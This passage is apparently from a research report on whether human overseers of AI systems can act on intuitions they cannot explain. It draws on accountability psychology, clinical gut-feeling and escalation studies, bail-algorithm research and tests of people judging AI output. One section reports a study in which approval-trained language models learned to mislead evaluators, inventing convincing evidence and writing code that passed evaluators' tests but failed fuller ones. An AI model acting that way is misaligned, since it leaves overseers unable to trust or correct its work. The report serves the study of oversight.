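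An employer could try the trick on an overseer by returning a proof the overseer had passed, pretending the overseer had flagged it, and asking what was wrong with it. An overseer who confidently explained the fault would show that their explanations need independent checking. The overseer in the pure case would say "I don't know", which is more useful than an invented fault in line 14 that engineers could spend a week investigating.

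### When analysing reasons makes judgment worse

Asking people for reasons might also change their judgments. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams, then compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the tasters than students who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

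Wilson and Schooler propose a different explanation for each kind of analysis. People who look for reasons tend to base their judgment on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter. People who evaluate every attribute find something good and something bad in each option, so the options start to look alike. The second effect would make an overseer worse at telling good work from bad. Someone who had to assess every step of a proof before giving a verdict might end up mildly uneasy about all proofs, including sound ones.

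The weight this evidence deserves is uncertain. The jam study was small, and its replication record is unclear. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) followed up by studying whether people who analyse their reasons are later less satisfied with what they chose, but they were from the same research group and measured satisfaction rather than accuracy. The students were also amateurs. An experienced mathematician knows which features of a proof matter and has words for them, so analysis should do less harm. The overseer in the pure case lacks those words and is more like the students, which is some reason to record the alarm before asking anything about it.

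### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Psychologists use the word "accountability" broadly, for any expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. They distinguish process accountability, in which people expect others to judge how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they expect others to judge only how it turned out. An overseer whose manager looks only at the scored record is under outcome accountability.

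In a 1996 experiment, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability improved the calibration of people's probability estimates, but outcome accountability did not. This seems to count against an overseer who can offer only a record, though expecting someone to judge your results is different from seeing those results and learning from them, which Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis cites this experiment among those in which accountability helped, but describes the research as a whole as a confusing patchwork.

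The timing of a demand for reasons also seems to matter. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), Tetlock and Kim had participants read other people's answers to a personality test and predict how those people would behave. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones, with more appropriate confidence, than those who did not have to justify anything. Participants who learned of the demand only after reading the test answers did not improve, because they had already formed their impressions and could only defend them. A manager who waits for an alarm before asking for reasons is making the same kind of late demand.

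The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue added to or subtracted from the answer independently, as when each missing reference makes a paper slightly more suspect. The advantage did not appear when the cues interacted, as when a short proof is suspicious only if the theorem is hard. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability encourages people to work out a rule for how much each cue counts, and such rules fail when the meaning of one cue depends on another.

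Spotting bad reasoning is mostly a task where cues interact. For example, whether "n is divisible by 4" is a fault depends on what the next line concludes from it. Process accountability might therefore give an overseer of AI reasoning little advantage, even though it helps people with simpler judgments. It may help less with those than the earlier studies suggest. The experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) found no effect on either, but people felt less confident about the judgments they had to justify, which could lead an overseer to withdraw a correct alarm.

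Process accountability can be applied even to an overseer who can't explain their verdicts. Someone who can't say what is wrong with a proof can still say how they read it, whether they read it twice, and whether they knew an engineer's opinion before giving their own. A manager could announce beforehand that the overseer will have to answer for these things, and separately record whether their alarms were correct. None of these experiments tested that combination on people who could not explain their verdicts, so its effect on calibration is unknown.

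The effect of being asked for reasons would depend heavily on who was asking. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, describes how people who must justify a decision tend to favour the style of thinking their colleagues respect. In an advertising agency, researchers answer to people who like numbers, while creative staff answer to people who like personal judgment. An overseer who answers to engineers might stop raising alarms that engineers would find unconvincing. The overseer's sensitivity would then fall unnoticed, because nobody asks an overseer to justify staying silent.

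## Hospital evidence on gut feelings used to trigger escalation

Doctors and nurses sometimes sense that a patient is in danger before they can say why. Hospitals have to decide how much weight to give such feelings, and some now let staff call for help because of a worry they can't explain. Several research teams have checked how often these worries prove right in routine patient care, where staff have more information than a half-second glimpse of a scan provides.

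### Feelings that contradict the examination

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children with a recent illness who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each visit, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the child seemed seriously ill, based on the history, observation and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling, which the study defined as an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. A doctor could therefore record a worry about a child who did not seem seriously ill. This makes it the hospital or clinic study closest to the pure case.

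The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. That gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, higher than the imaginary overseer's 16. Only 2 of the 46 alarms, or about 4%, were right because serious infections were so rare in this group. The absence of a gut feeling only lowered the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%.

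The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only six sick children. If the doctors had sensed something wrong with one of them instead of two, the likelihood ratio would have been about 13. Van den Bruel and colleagues also point out that the result may be biased, because doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling about them. Hospitals therefore had more chances to find an infection in those children. The researchers think this matters less for the children who seemed well, most of whom doctors had not referred.

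Of the 21 children in the whole study who went into hospital with a serious infection, doctors did not refer nine at the first visit. In four of those nine cases, the doctor had a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong, but nothing obliged anyone to act on it.

Van den Bruel and colleagues then looked at what had prompted gut feelings about children who seemed well. Convulsions, weight loss, drowsiness and abnormal breathing made a gut feeling more likely, while a high temperature made no difference. Parents' concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones raised the odds of a gut feeling about 36-fold. That figure may be too high, because the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. Unrecorded cues and differences between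 doctors could account for some of the rest.

Modelling the feelings also revealed a possible mistake in them. Doctors were less likely to have a gut feeling about a child with diarrhoea, although diarrhoea can be an early sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor who could explain the feeling might have said "it's only a stomach bug", and a colleague could have objected. There was no such explanation, so researchers found the possible mistake only by comparing thousands of cases.

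### A weaker signal in an emergency department

Gut feeling performed much less well in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), a study of 162 children with fever in a hospital emergency department in Riga, Latvia. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children with a serious bacterial infection and 19 of the 116 without one, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The paper misleadingly calls this "not significantly predictive". A signal with no predictive value has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1, so gut feeling did predict serious infection, though weakly.

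The two studies measured different things. The doctors in Riga recorded any intuition that a child might be seriously ill, whether or not it went against their examination. In 21 of the 23 cases where they were right, the child also had a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath, so most of these feelings could be explained. The hospital sent the least urgent cases to a separate doctor who took no part in the study, which probably removed many of the children who were easiest to recognise as healthy. The results also call for caution because the study included only 11% of the eligible children on the recruitment days.

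Although the likelihood ratio was lower in Riga, 55% of alarms there were correct, compared with 4% in Flanders, because 28% of the children in Riga had a serious infection. A hospital that judged doctors by the share of their alarms that were correct would therefore rate the Riga doctors higher, even though they were worse at telling which children had a serious infection.

Urbane and colleagues also asked doctors about the opposite feeling, reassurance that the illness would clear up by itself. Doctors felt reassured about 46 children, and only two of them had a serious infection. In the mammogram experiments, by contrast, a low rating was no evidence that cancer was absent. A doctor at the bedside can look for positive signs of health, such as a child who plays and drinks, while a mammogram may offer no equivalent. But 46 children are too few to justify relying on the absence of worry.

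### Nurses who scored their worry

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do, so they have a better chance of noticing a change. At the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on two medical and two surgical units to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again whenever it changed. Scores of 0 and 1 meant the patient was not getting worse, while 2 to 4 indicated increasing worry that the patient was. The nurses returned 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

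On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of going to intensive care. A score of 3 or 4 raised it to 2.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and a score of 4 raised it to 5.8%, with a likelihood ratio of 40.4. (The paper's discussion gives 40.4 for scores of 3 and above, but its results section and abstract both give it for a score of 4 alone.)

| Signal | Outcome | Share of all cases with the outcome | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged cases with the outcome |
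|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling about children who seemed well, Flanders | Serious infection | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Gut feeling in an emergency department, Riga | Serious bacterial infection | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |
| Worry score of 3 or 4, Mayo Clinic | Intensive care within 24 hours | 0.15% | 17.8 | 2.6% |
| Worry score of 4, Mayo Clinic | Intensive care within 24 hours | 0.15% | 40.4 | 5.8% |

Transfer to intensive care is a strict test of whether a nurse's worry was justified, because doctors can often treat a deteriorating patient on the ward. The researchers therefore had three reviewers, who did not know the nurse's score, look back at 492 cases in which a nurse had signalled a possible deterioration. In 380 cases (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit.

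The intensive care figures have a different weakness, because a nurse's worry can help cause the transfer it appears to predict. When worry rose to 4, nurses called a doctor or other clinician 98% of the time, and a call to the hospital's emergency team followed within a day in 63% of cases. If such a call persuaded a doctor to move the patient to intensive care as a precaution, the transfer would count as a correct prediction. Hogarth's physician is a much more extreme example, because he was giving his patients the typhoid he predicted. The reviewers' verdicts are less open to this objection, but they covered only cases that nurses had flagged, so they don't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

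It is also unclear how well two nurses would agree about the same patient. A second, senior nurse also scored 611 patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. However, nurses gave a score of 2 or more at the start of only about 2% of shifts. If the 611 were typical, two nurses who each picked that many patients at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would usually say no. The researchers do not report a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

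Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the nurses' accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate analysis. The nurses knew their patients' vital signs (measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure) and could reason about them. The researchers suggest that some of the accuracy must come from pattern recognition, since the worry score did better than most published formulas based on vital signs. That doesn't follow, because a nurse who notices that a patient has stopped making sense has information that many formulas lack and can explain why it is worrying. The study is good evidence that hospitals should record nurses' worry, but weaker evidence about people who cannot give reasons.

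### What experience changes

The studies seem to disagree about whether experience makes such feelings more accurate. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68% of the possible deteriorations signalled by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those signalled by other nurses. In Flanders, experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their junior colleagues. However, the odds that a doctor would have a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment fell by about 5% with each extra year of experience, a trend that only just reached statistical significance.

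The results may be compatible. The Mayo nurses scored all their worry, whether or not they could explain it, so anything they learned on the job could improve their scores. The Belgian doctors, however, recorded gut feelings separately from the clinical impression, which covered what they could explain. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors have gradually absorbed the cues behind their gut feelings into their conscious assessments, which would mean that they sense no more than junior doctors but can explain more of it.

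This fits badly with the Dreyfus brothers' account, in which people start with rules and leave them behind as they become expert. If years of practice and feedback turn doctors' hunches into reasons they can state, an overseer who still cannot explain a single alarm after thousands of scored cases may have had the wrong sort of training. A junior doctor who sends a child to hospital usually learns the diagnosis as well as whether the worry was justified. An overseer who learns only "right" or "wrong" gets much less help putting what they noticed into words.

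### Parents' worry

Parents usually have no medical training but know what their child is normally like. Mills and colleagues (2025) found that when parents worried that their child was getting worse, 6.9% of the children went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of other children. The parents may not have noticed anything the staff had missed, because parents also worry when a child is obviously very ill or when the doctors look worried.

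In Riga, parental concern was almost useless for identifying serious bacterial infections. Urbane and colleagues asked parents whether the illness seemed different from, or more severe than, earlier ones. Parents said yes for 38 of the 46 children with a serious bacterial infection and for 67 of the 114 without one, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Most parents who take a feverish child to an emergency department presumably think the illness is different, so their concern doesn't distinguish the children who need help from the rest. The same parents' concern might have been more informative at the family doctor's, where many visits are for routine coughs and colds.

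In the Belgian study, parents' concern strongly influenced doctors' gut feelings. When a parent and a doctor are both worried, the doctor may be worried largely because the parent is, so a hospital that treated their concerns as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios could overstate the evidence. The same problem would arise if two overseers of an AI system talked to each other before giving their verdicts.

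### How worry became a reason to call

Many hospitals have a rapid response team of clinicians with special expertise in patients who are suddenly getting worse. Ward nurses usually rely on an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, to decide when to call the team. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system from Queensland, Australia, in which 3 points may prompt a nurse to measure vital signs again within an hour, while 8 points require an emergency call.

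Some of these systems also include a "worried" criterion, which allows a nurse to call for help because they think the patient is deteriorating, even if every measurement is normal. Byrne and colleagues cite a review at one hospital where worry or concern, without any objective trigger, prompted nearly a quarter of rapid response calls.

Dutch researchers broke nurses' worry down into a list, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, of signs such as changes in a patient's mental state or behaviour. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, a study of the list concluded that it improved on calling criteria based on vital signs alone. Like the list of infection signs that Kahneman and Klein describe, it lets a nurse give reasons for part of a hunch over the telephone. In some countries, general practitioners can also refer a patient for cancer tests because of a gut feeling, without the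 specific symptoms otherwise required.

A hospital that uses worry to trigger escalation must decide how much worry is enough. At the Mayo Clinic, worry scores rose to 2 or more during a shift 1,430 times, or about once in 22 patient-shifts, but rose to 4 only 92 times, or about once in 340. Sending a team to every patient with a score of 2 or more would create about 15 times as much work as waiting for a 4, but would presumably catch more patients early. With several levels of alarm, a hospital can match the response to the score, such as a telephone call for a 2 and an immediate visit for a 4. Such graded responses are not possible when an overseer can only say "wrong" or stay silent.

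### Trusting a hunch but not reporting it

People who are allowed to call for help because they are worried may still not do so. For *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* (2026), Jones, Brown and colleagues interviewed 27 nurses at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, about how they reported that a patient might be deteriorating. Experienced nurses said they trusted their "gut feeling", "radar" or "hunch", but the nurses preferred not to call for help on that basis alone. One explained, "You can't say to doctors, 'Oh I feel like something's not quite right'."

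Many nurses looked for evidence before calling a doctor. One did an ECG because she expected the doctor to ask for it. A doctor said he appreciated this kind of preparation because it made his job easier. A two-minute check that finds a cause helps everybody. But a nurse's hunch is useful mainly because it can come before the vital signs change, and a nurse who waits for an abnormal number loses that advantage.

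Other nurses were bolder. One pressed the emergency button even though a junior doctor disagreed, citing "caregiver concern". This category gave her an official reason when she might otherwise have had only a feeling. The interviews were all at one hospital, and the interviewer worked there, so the nurses may have been more willing to describe good practice than bad.

Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, watched what staff did. Over 105 hours in two English hospital organisations, a researcher recorded 151 occasions when someone reported a change or deterioration in a patient's condition. Concern about an early warning score had prompted only about half of them. The researchers could classify 137 of the reports:

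| Type of report | Share | What the caller offered |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome focused | 42% | Evidence, and a clear idea of what the patient needed |
| Informative | 36% | An abnormal score, usually with little worry |
| General concern | 19% | A worry, with no stated cause and no particular request |
| Spontaneous | 4% | An informal conversation in a shared workspace |

An overseer in the pure case could offer only general concern, and Ede and colleagues say that these reports often rested on a gut feeling. Some of the callers had very little authority. In one case, a healthcare assistant helping a patient to walk noticed that the patient was more breathless than in earlier sessions. She told the nurse in charge, who sent the doctors on their ward round to that patient next, and they ordered a chest X-ray. The assistant did not have to know what was wrong, though she could say what had changed.

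"Informative" reports were nearly twice as common. Staff often made them because the rules required it, and said something like "just to let you know". A hospital that accepts only reports with a number attached would keep these and lose the general concerns, which is the wrong choice if the aim is to find patients in danger. But staff know which kind of report gets a response. One told the researcher that a caller who doesn't use the right language may not be taken seriously.

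How staff respond to a call also affects whether nurses call again. A senior nurse in Perth said that nurses who are not listened to stop calling and try to cope alone. The doctors complained that constant calls about minor abnormalities wore down their attention. At the Mayo Clinic, where clinicians had not been told what the worry scores meant, they came to the bedside in only 43% of cases even when a nurse's worry had risen to 4. A call that others are free to ignore comes close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

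### Martha's Rule

England's National Health Service has also given patients and their families the right to raise an alarm. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis while in hospital with a pancreatic injury. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

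Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can do the same. Someone asking for a review doesn't have to name an illness or point to an abnormal measurement.

The first hospitals began reporting Martha's Rule calls in September 2024, and the programme expanded to all acute inpatient hospital sites in August 2025. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the totals up to the end of March 2026.

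| Who called | Calls | Related to acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Calls from anxious relatives have not overwhelmed hospitals so far, though critics of such schemes might expect them to. In March 2026 there were 1,180 calls, or roughly one for every 1,300 hospital admissions, although some hospitals were still introducing the scheme.

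Of the 9,145 calls that did not concern acute deterioration (68% of the total), 3,340 raised some other clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a missed medicine, and 3,360 were about communication or plans for leaving hospital. Counting these 9,145 calls as false alarms would be a mistake, because a relative may correctly sense that something is wrong but misidentify the problem. The same could be true of an overseer whose alarm leads engineers to find a badly worded question instead of a faulty proof. Anyone who scores alarms therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a success.

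Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 1,832 led to advice but no change in treatment, 1,930 led to changes such as scans, fluids or new medicines, and 574 led to a transfer or a specialist referral. In its May announcement, NHS England called the 524 transfers and referrals recorded by February "potentially life-saving interventions". In the fuller figures for March, only about 200 of the 574 were transfers to intensive care or high-dependency units. Another 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to specialist wards, and the rest included moves to different hospitals and a category labelled "other".

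In many cases, callers had evidently noticed something that early warning scores did not reflect. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 81% of those cases, the score was too low to trigger a review by the usual route, yet 69% of these low-scoring patients later had a transfer, a referral or another change in treatment.

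In the other 19%, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, but somebody still felt the need to call. In those cases, a worried person may have been needed to make sure that someone acted on the score, rather than to detect the problem.

None of these figures gives a likelihood ratio, because hospitals did not record how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling. The figures also leave out patients whom the scores identified without a call, so they cannot show whether people or scores are better at finding patients in danger. NHS England warns against using the data to compare the two.

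### Whether patients did better

An accurate alarm does not necessarily help the patient. If a relative calls at noon and the patient moves to intensive care at two o'clock, the patient might have moved at three anyway, after a nurse's next blood pressure reading. An hour can matter a great deal in sepsis, but the records do not show what would have happened without the call. The Belgian and Mayo studies have the same limitation, because they compared feelings with outcomes but did not compare patients whose doctors had to act on such feelings with patients whose doctors did not have to. Van den Bruel and colleagues said only that acting on gut feeling had the "potential" to catch two of the six missed infections.

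Even tools with clear rules can predict well without improving outcomes. Romero-Brufau and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was not yet strong evidence that early warning scores improve outcomes. The benefit can be lost if the team arrives late, finds nothing, or finds something it can't treat, and each visit takes clinicians away from other patients.

The interim report of the independent evaluation of Martha's Rule, which NHS England summarised in May 2026, concentrated on three hospital sites and did not settle the matter. Patients, families and staff there felt that the rule had given them more of a voice, but some patients still did not know what had happened after they called. The researchers also found barriers for people who might need the rule most, including patients who were isolated, had cognitive impairments or had difficulty with the language. In a survey of 2,047 people,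 32% had heard of the rule, and people with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it.

SafetyNet's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a three-year national study that will examine how the rule affects patients' outcomes. Researchers could use the staggered introduction to compare hospitals that began in 2024 with those that joined a year later. But the first group volunteered, and hospitals that volunteer for a safety scheme may already be better at listening. Randomly assigning hospitals to start early or late would have given a clearer answer.

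The NHS is expanding Martha's Rule before evidence on outcomes is available. Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha’s Rule* (2026) reports that the standard contract for 2026/27 requires all trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, to adopt the rule's core components. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a September 2026 plan to extend the rule to every accident and emergency department by March 2028. This may be a reasonable gamble, given the harm a missed case of sepsis can do.

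### An alarm that makes somebody else look

The schemes differ in who may raise an alarm, but they all use it in much the same way.

| Scheme | Who has the worry | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Van den Bruel and colleagues | A doctor seeing a child | A full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and advice to the parents on what to watch for |
| "Worried" criterion | A ward nurse | An assessment by the rapid response team |
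| Referral for suspected cancer | A general practitioner | Tests or an appointment with a specialist |
| Martha's Rule | A patient, relative or member of staff | A review by a different team |

In each case, someone must look at the patient because of the worry, but the responders base any treatment on what they find in their own examination. A nurse who feels that a patient is deteriorating, for example, cannot use that feeling as grounds for ordering surgery.

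A false alarm does little harm when a gut feeling prompts only a second look. In Flanders, acting on all 46 gut feelings about children who seemed well would have meant 46 careful second looks to find two serious infections. Many parents would think that worthwhile. Giving all 46 children a course of strong antibiotics would be much harder to defend. Van den Bruel and colleagues did not even want inexperienced doctors to send every such child to hospital, because that could have overwhelmed emergency departments.

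The arrangement also splits the duty to give reasons. The caller has to justify only the call, and "I was worried" is enough. The responder has to justify any treatment and can point to a blood test or a scan, so nobody has to defend a serious decision with a feeling alone. Martha's Rule adds a further protection by bringing in a different team, since the one in charge may already have dismissed the worry.

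All this depends on a responder who can find out what the caller could not. A rapid response team has laboratory tests, scanners and specialist knowledge. If the team finds nothing, staff can still measure the patient's vital signs every hour, and a real illness will usually become apparent. But waiting doesn't make a flaw in a proof easier to see. If an overseer flags a piece of reasoning beyond human ability, a more senior mathematician may find nothing and not know whether the overseer was wrong or the fault was too well hidden.

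The hospital design would therefore suit AI oversight best where a good check exists but is too slow or expensive to use on everything. In the earlier example, the overseer raised 125 alarms over 1,000 answers. Suppose each answer is a bridge design that takes a month to test. Engineers who tested only the flagged designs would find 80 of the 100 faulty ones with an eighth of the work, and could explain each rejection from the test results. They would miss the other 20, so they would also need to test a random sample of the designs the overseer had passed.

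## Tests and field records of people judging AI output

People have watched over sick patients for centuries, and nobody has that much experience with AI systems. But researchers have studied what happened when public officials overruled a computer's predictions, and have tested people on answers that language models wrote. The results give some idea of whether anyone has a calibrated intuition about AI reasoning, or could acquire one.

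### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-protection hotline a program that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Staff decided which calls to investigate. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the program wrong data, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

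De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to test whether people follow a wrong score as readily as a right one. They compared the scores that staff saw on 11,802 calls with the scores the program should have produced. Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Staff did better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited the families then accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second.

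A decision to turn down a call was weak evidence that its label was wrong. Staff turned down 43% of the wrongly labelled calls and 34% of all labelled calls, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 or a little more. For scores that were too low, the ratio was about 2. These figures may understate what staff noticed, because staff could have good reasons to turn down a call with an accurate score, such as a recent investigation of the same family. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the program should have displayed, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to a child's safety.

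The staff could form their own view of a family and notice that it differed from the score, without any feel for the program's reasoning. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records, which held the correct data, and had done the job before the program existed. An overseer of superhuman proofs can't work out the answer separately and compare. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the program arrived would do as well as those who had learned the job without it.

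### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions are closer to the pure case, because algorithms usually predict defendants' behaviour better than judges do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system, based on factors like age and past convictions. It estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

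Scoring these decisions is difficult because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could work around this because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, so their cases indicated how that whole group would behave if released. The researchers used those cases to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did, since a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

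By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overruled the algorithm at random. The 10% who did not do worse than the algorithm beat it, a finding that remains in the version published in 2025.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail, they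 jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

The successful minority is evidence that some people can improve on a system that predicts better than most of their colleagues, but these people would be hard to identify. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, including roughly 110 in which they overruled the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performed. It would take far fewer cases to identify an overseer with a likelihood ratio of 16. An employer choosing among people with weaker abilities could need thousands of scored cases, and couldn't rely on seniority instead.

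Other bail research shows that judges follow or overrule an algorithm for reasons other than agreeing or disagreeing with its prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed. One likely reason is that judges find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

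People may also keep following a tool after it has changed drastically. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes immigration officers whose tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The officers overruled its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases the officers approved. A fall in interventions could therefore mean that a system has improved, that its overseers notice less, or that they have learned what their supervisors will accept.

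### Training a system to win approval

Unlike bail algorithms, language models can go through training that resembles testing different ways of presenting an answer to see which one people will accept. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

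Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its answers more correct or just more convincing. The models were small by current standards. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could run it and write their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after the approval training.

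| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers people did not approve, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 59% → 35% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct, but people approved more of them. In the first experiment, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. Most evaluators became worse at judging answers, although they spent at least as much time on those from the trained models as on the earlier ones. When the researchers trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

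The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs were good at passing the tests that evaluators tended to write. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set and was clear enough for an evaluator to find the mistake.

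On the reading task, people also became more likely to say they were certain that a wrong answer was right. This is worrying for calibration, but Wen and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure. The models are also old and the evaluators had little time, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how well an experienced overseer would judge a current system. The experiment does show that ordinary training of a model can make people worse at judging it, even if no one intends that.

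More time might not make checking pleasant or efficient. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and look for mistakes where it was weak, which is how an overseer might begin to develop a feel for the AI's errors. The study examined how people approached the work and what they needed, so it doesn't show whether this strategy caught more mistakes.

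### What agreement between experts can prove

Unlike student tests, much of the work people want from AI has no answer key. AISI is particularly concerned about AI systems that help with AI research, where tasks such as giving research advice may have no single verifiable solution. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people and models judge such work in *TASTE*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers in the field to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

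Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Agreement was 59% when the researcher reported strong confidence. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from the other pair was 49% overall and 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. The samples are small enough that the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance, but a researcher's confidence seems to have carried some information even when the average opinion carried almost none.

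The discussions also revealed reasons for disagreement that scores alone would not have shown. By Baig and colleagues' count, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. In another 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. A researcher who could only say "I don't like it" could not have discovered that the cause was a misread sentence.

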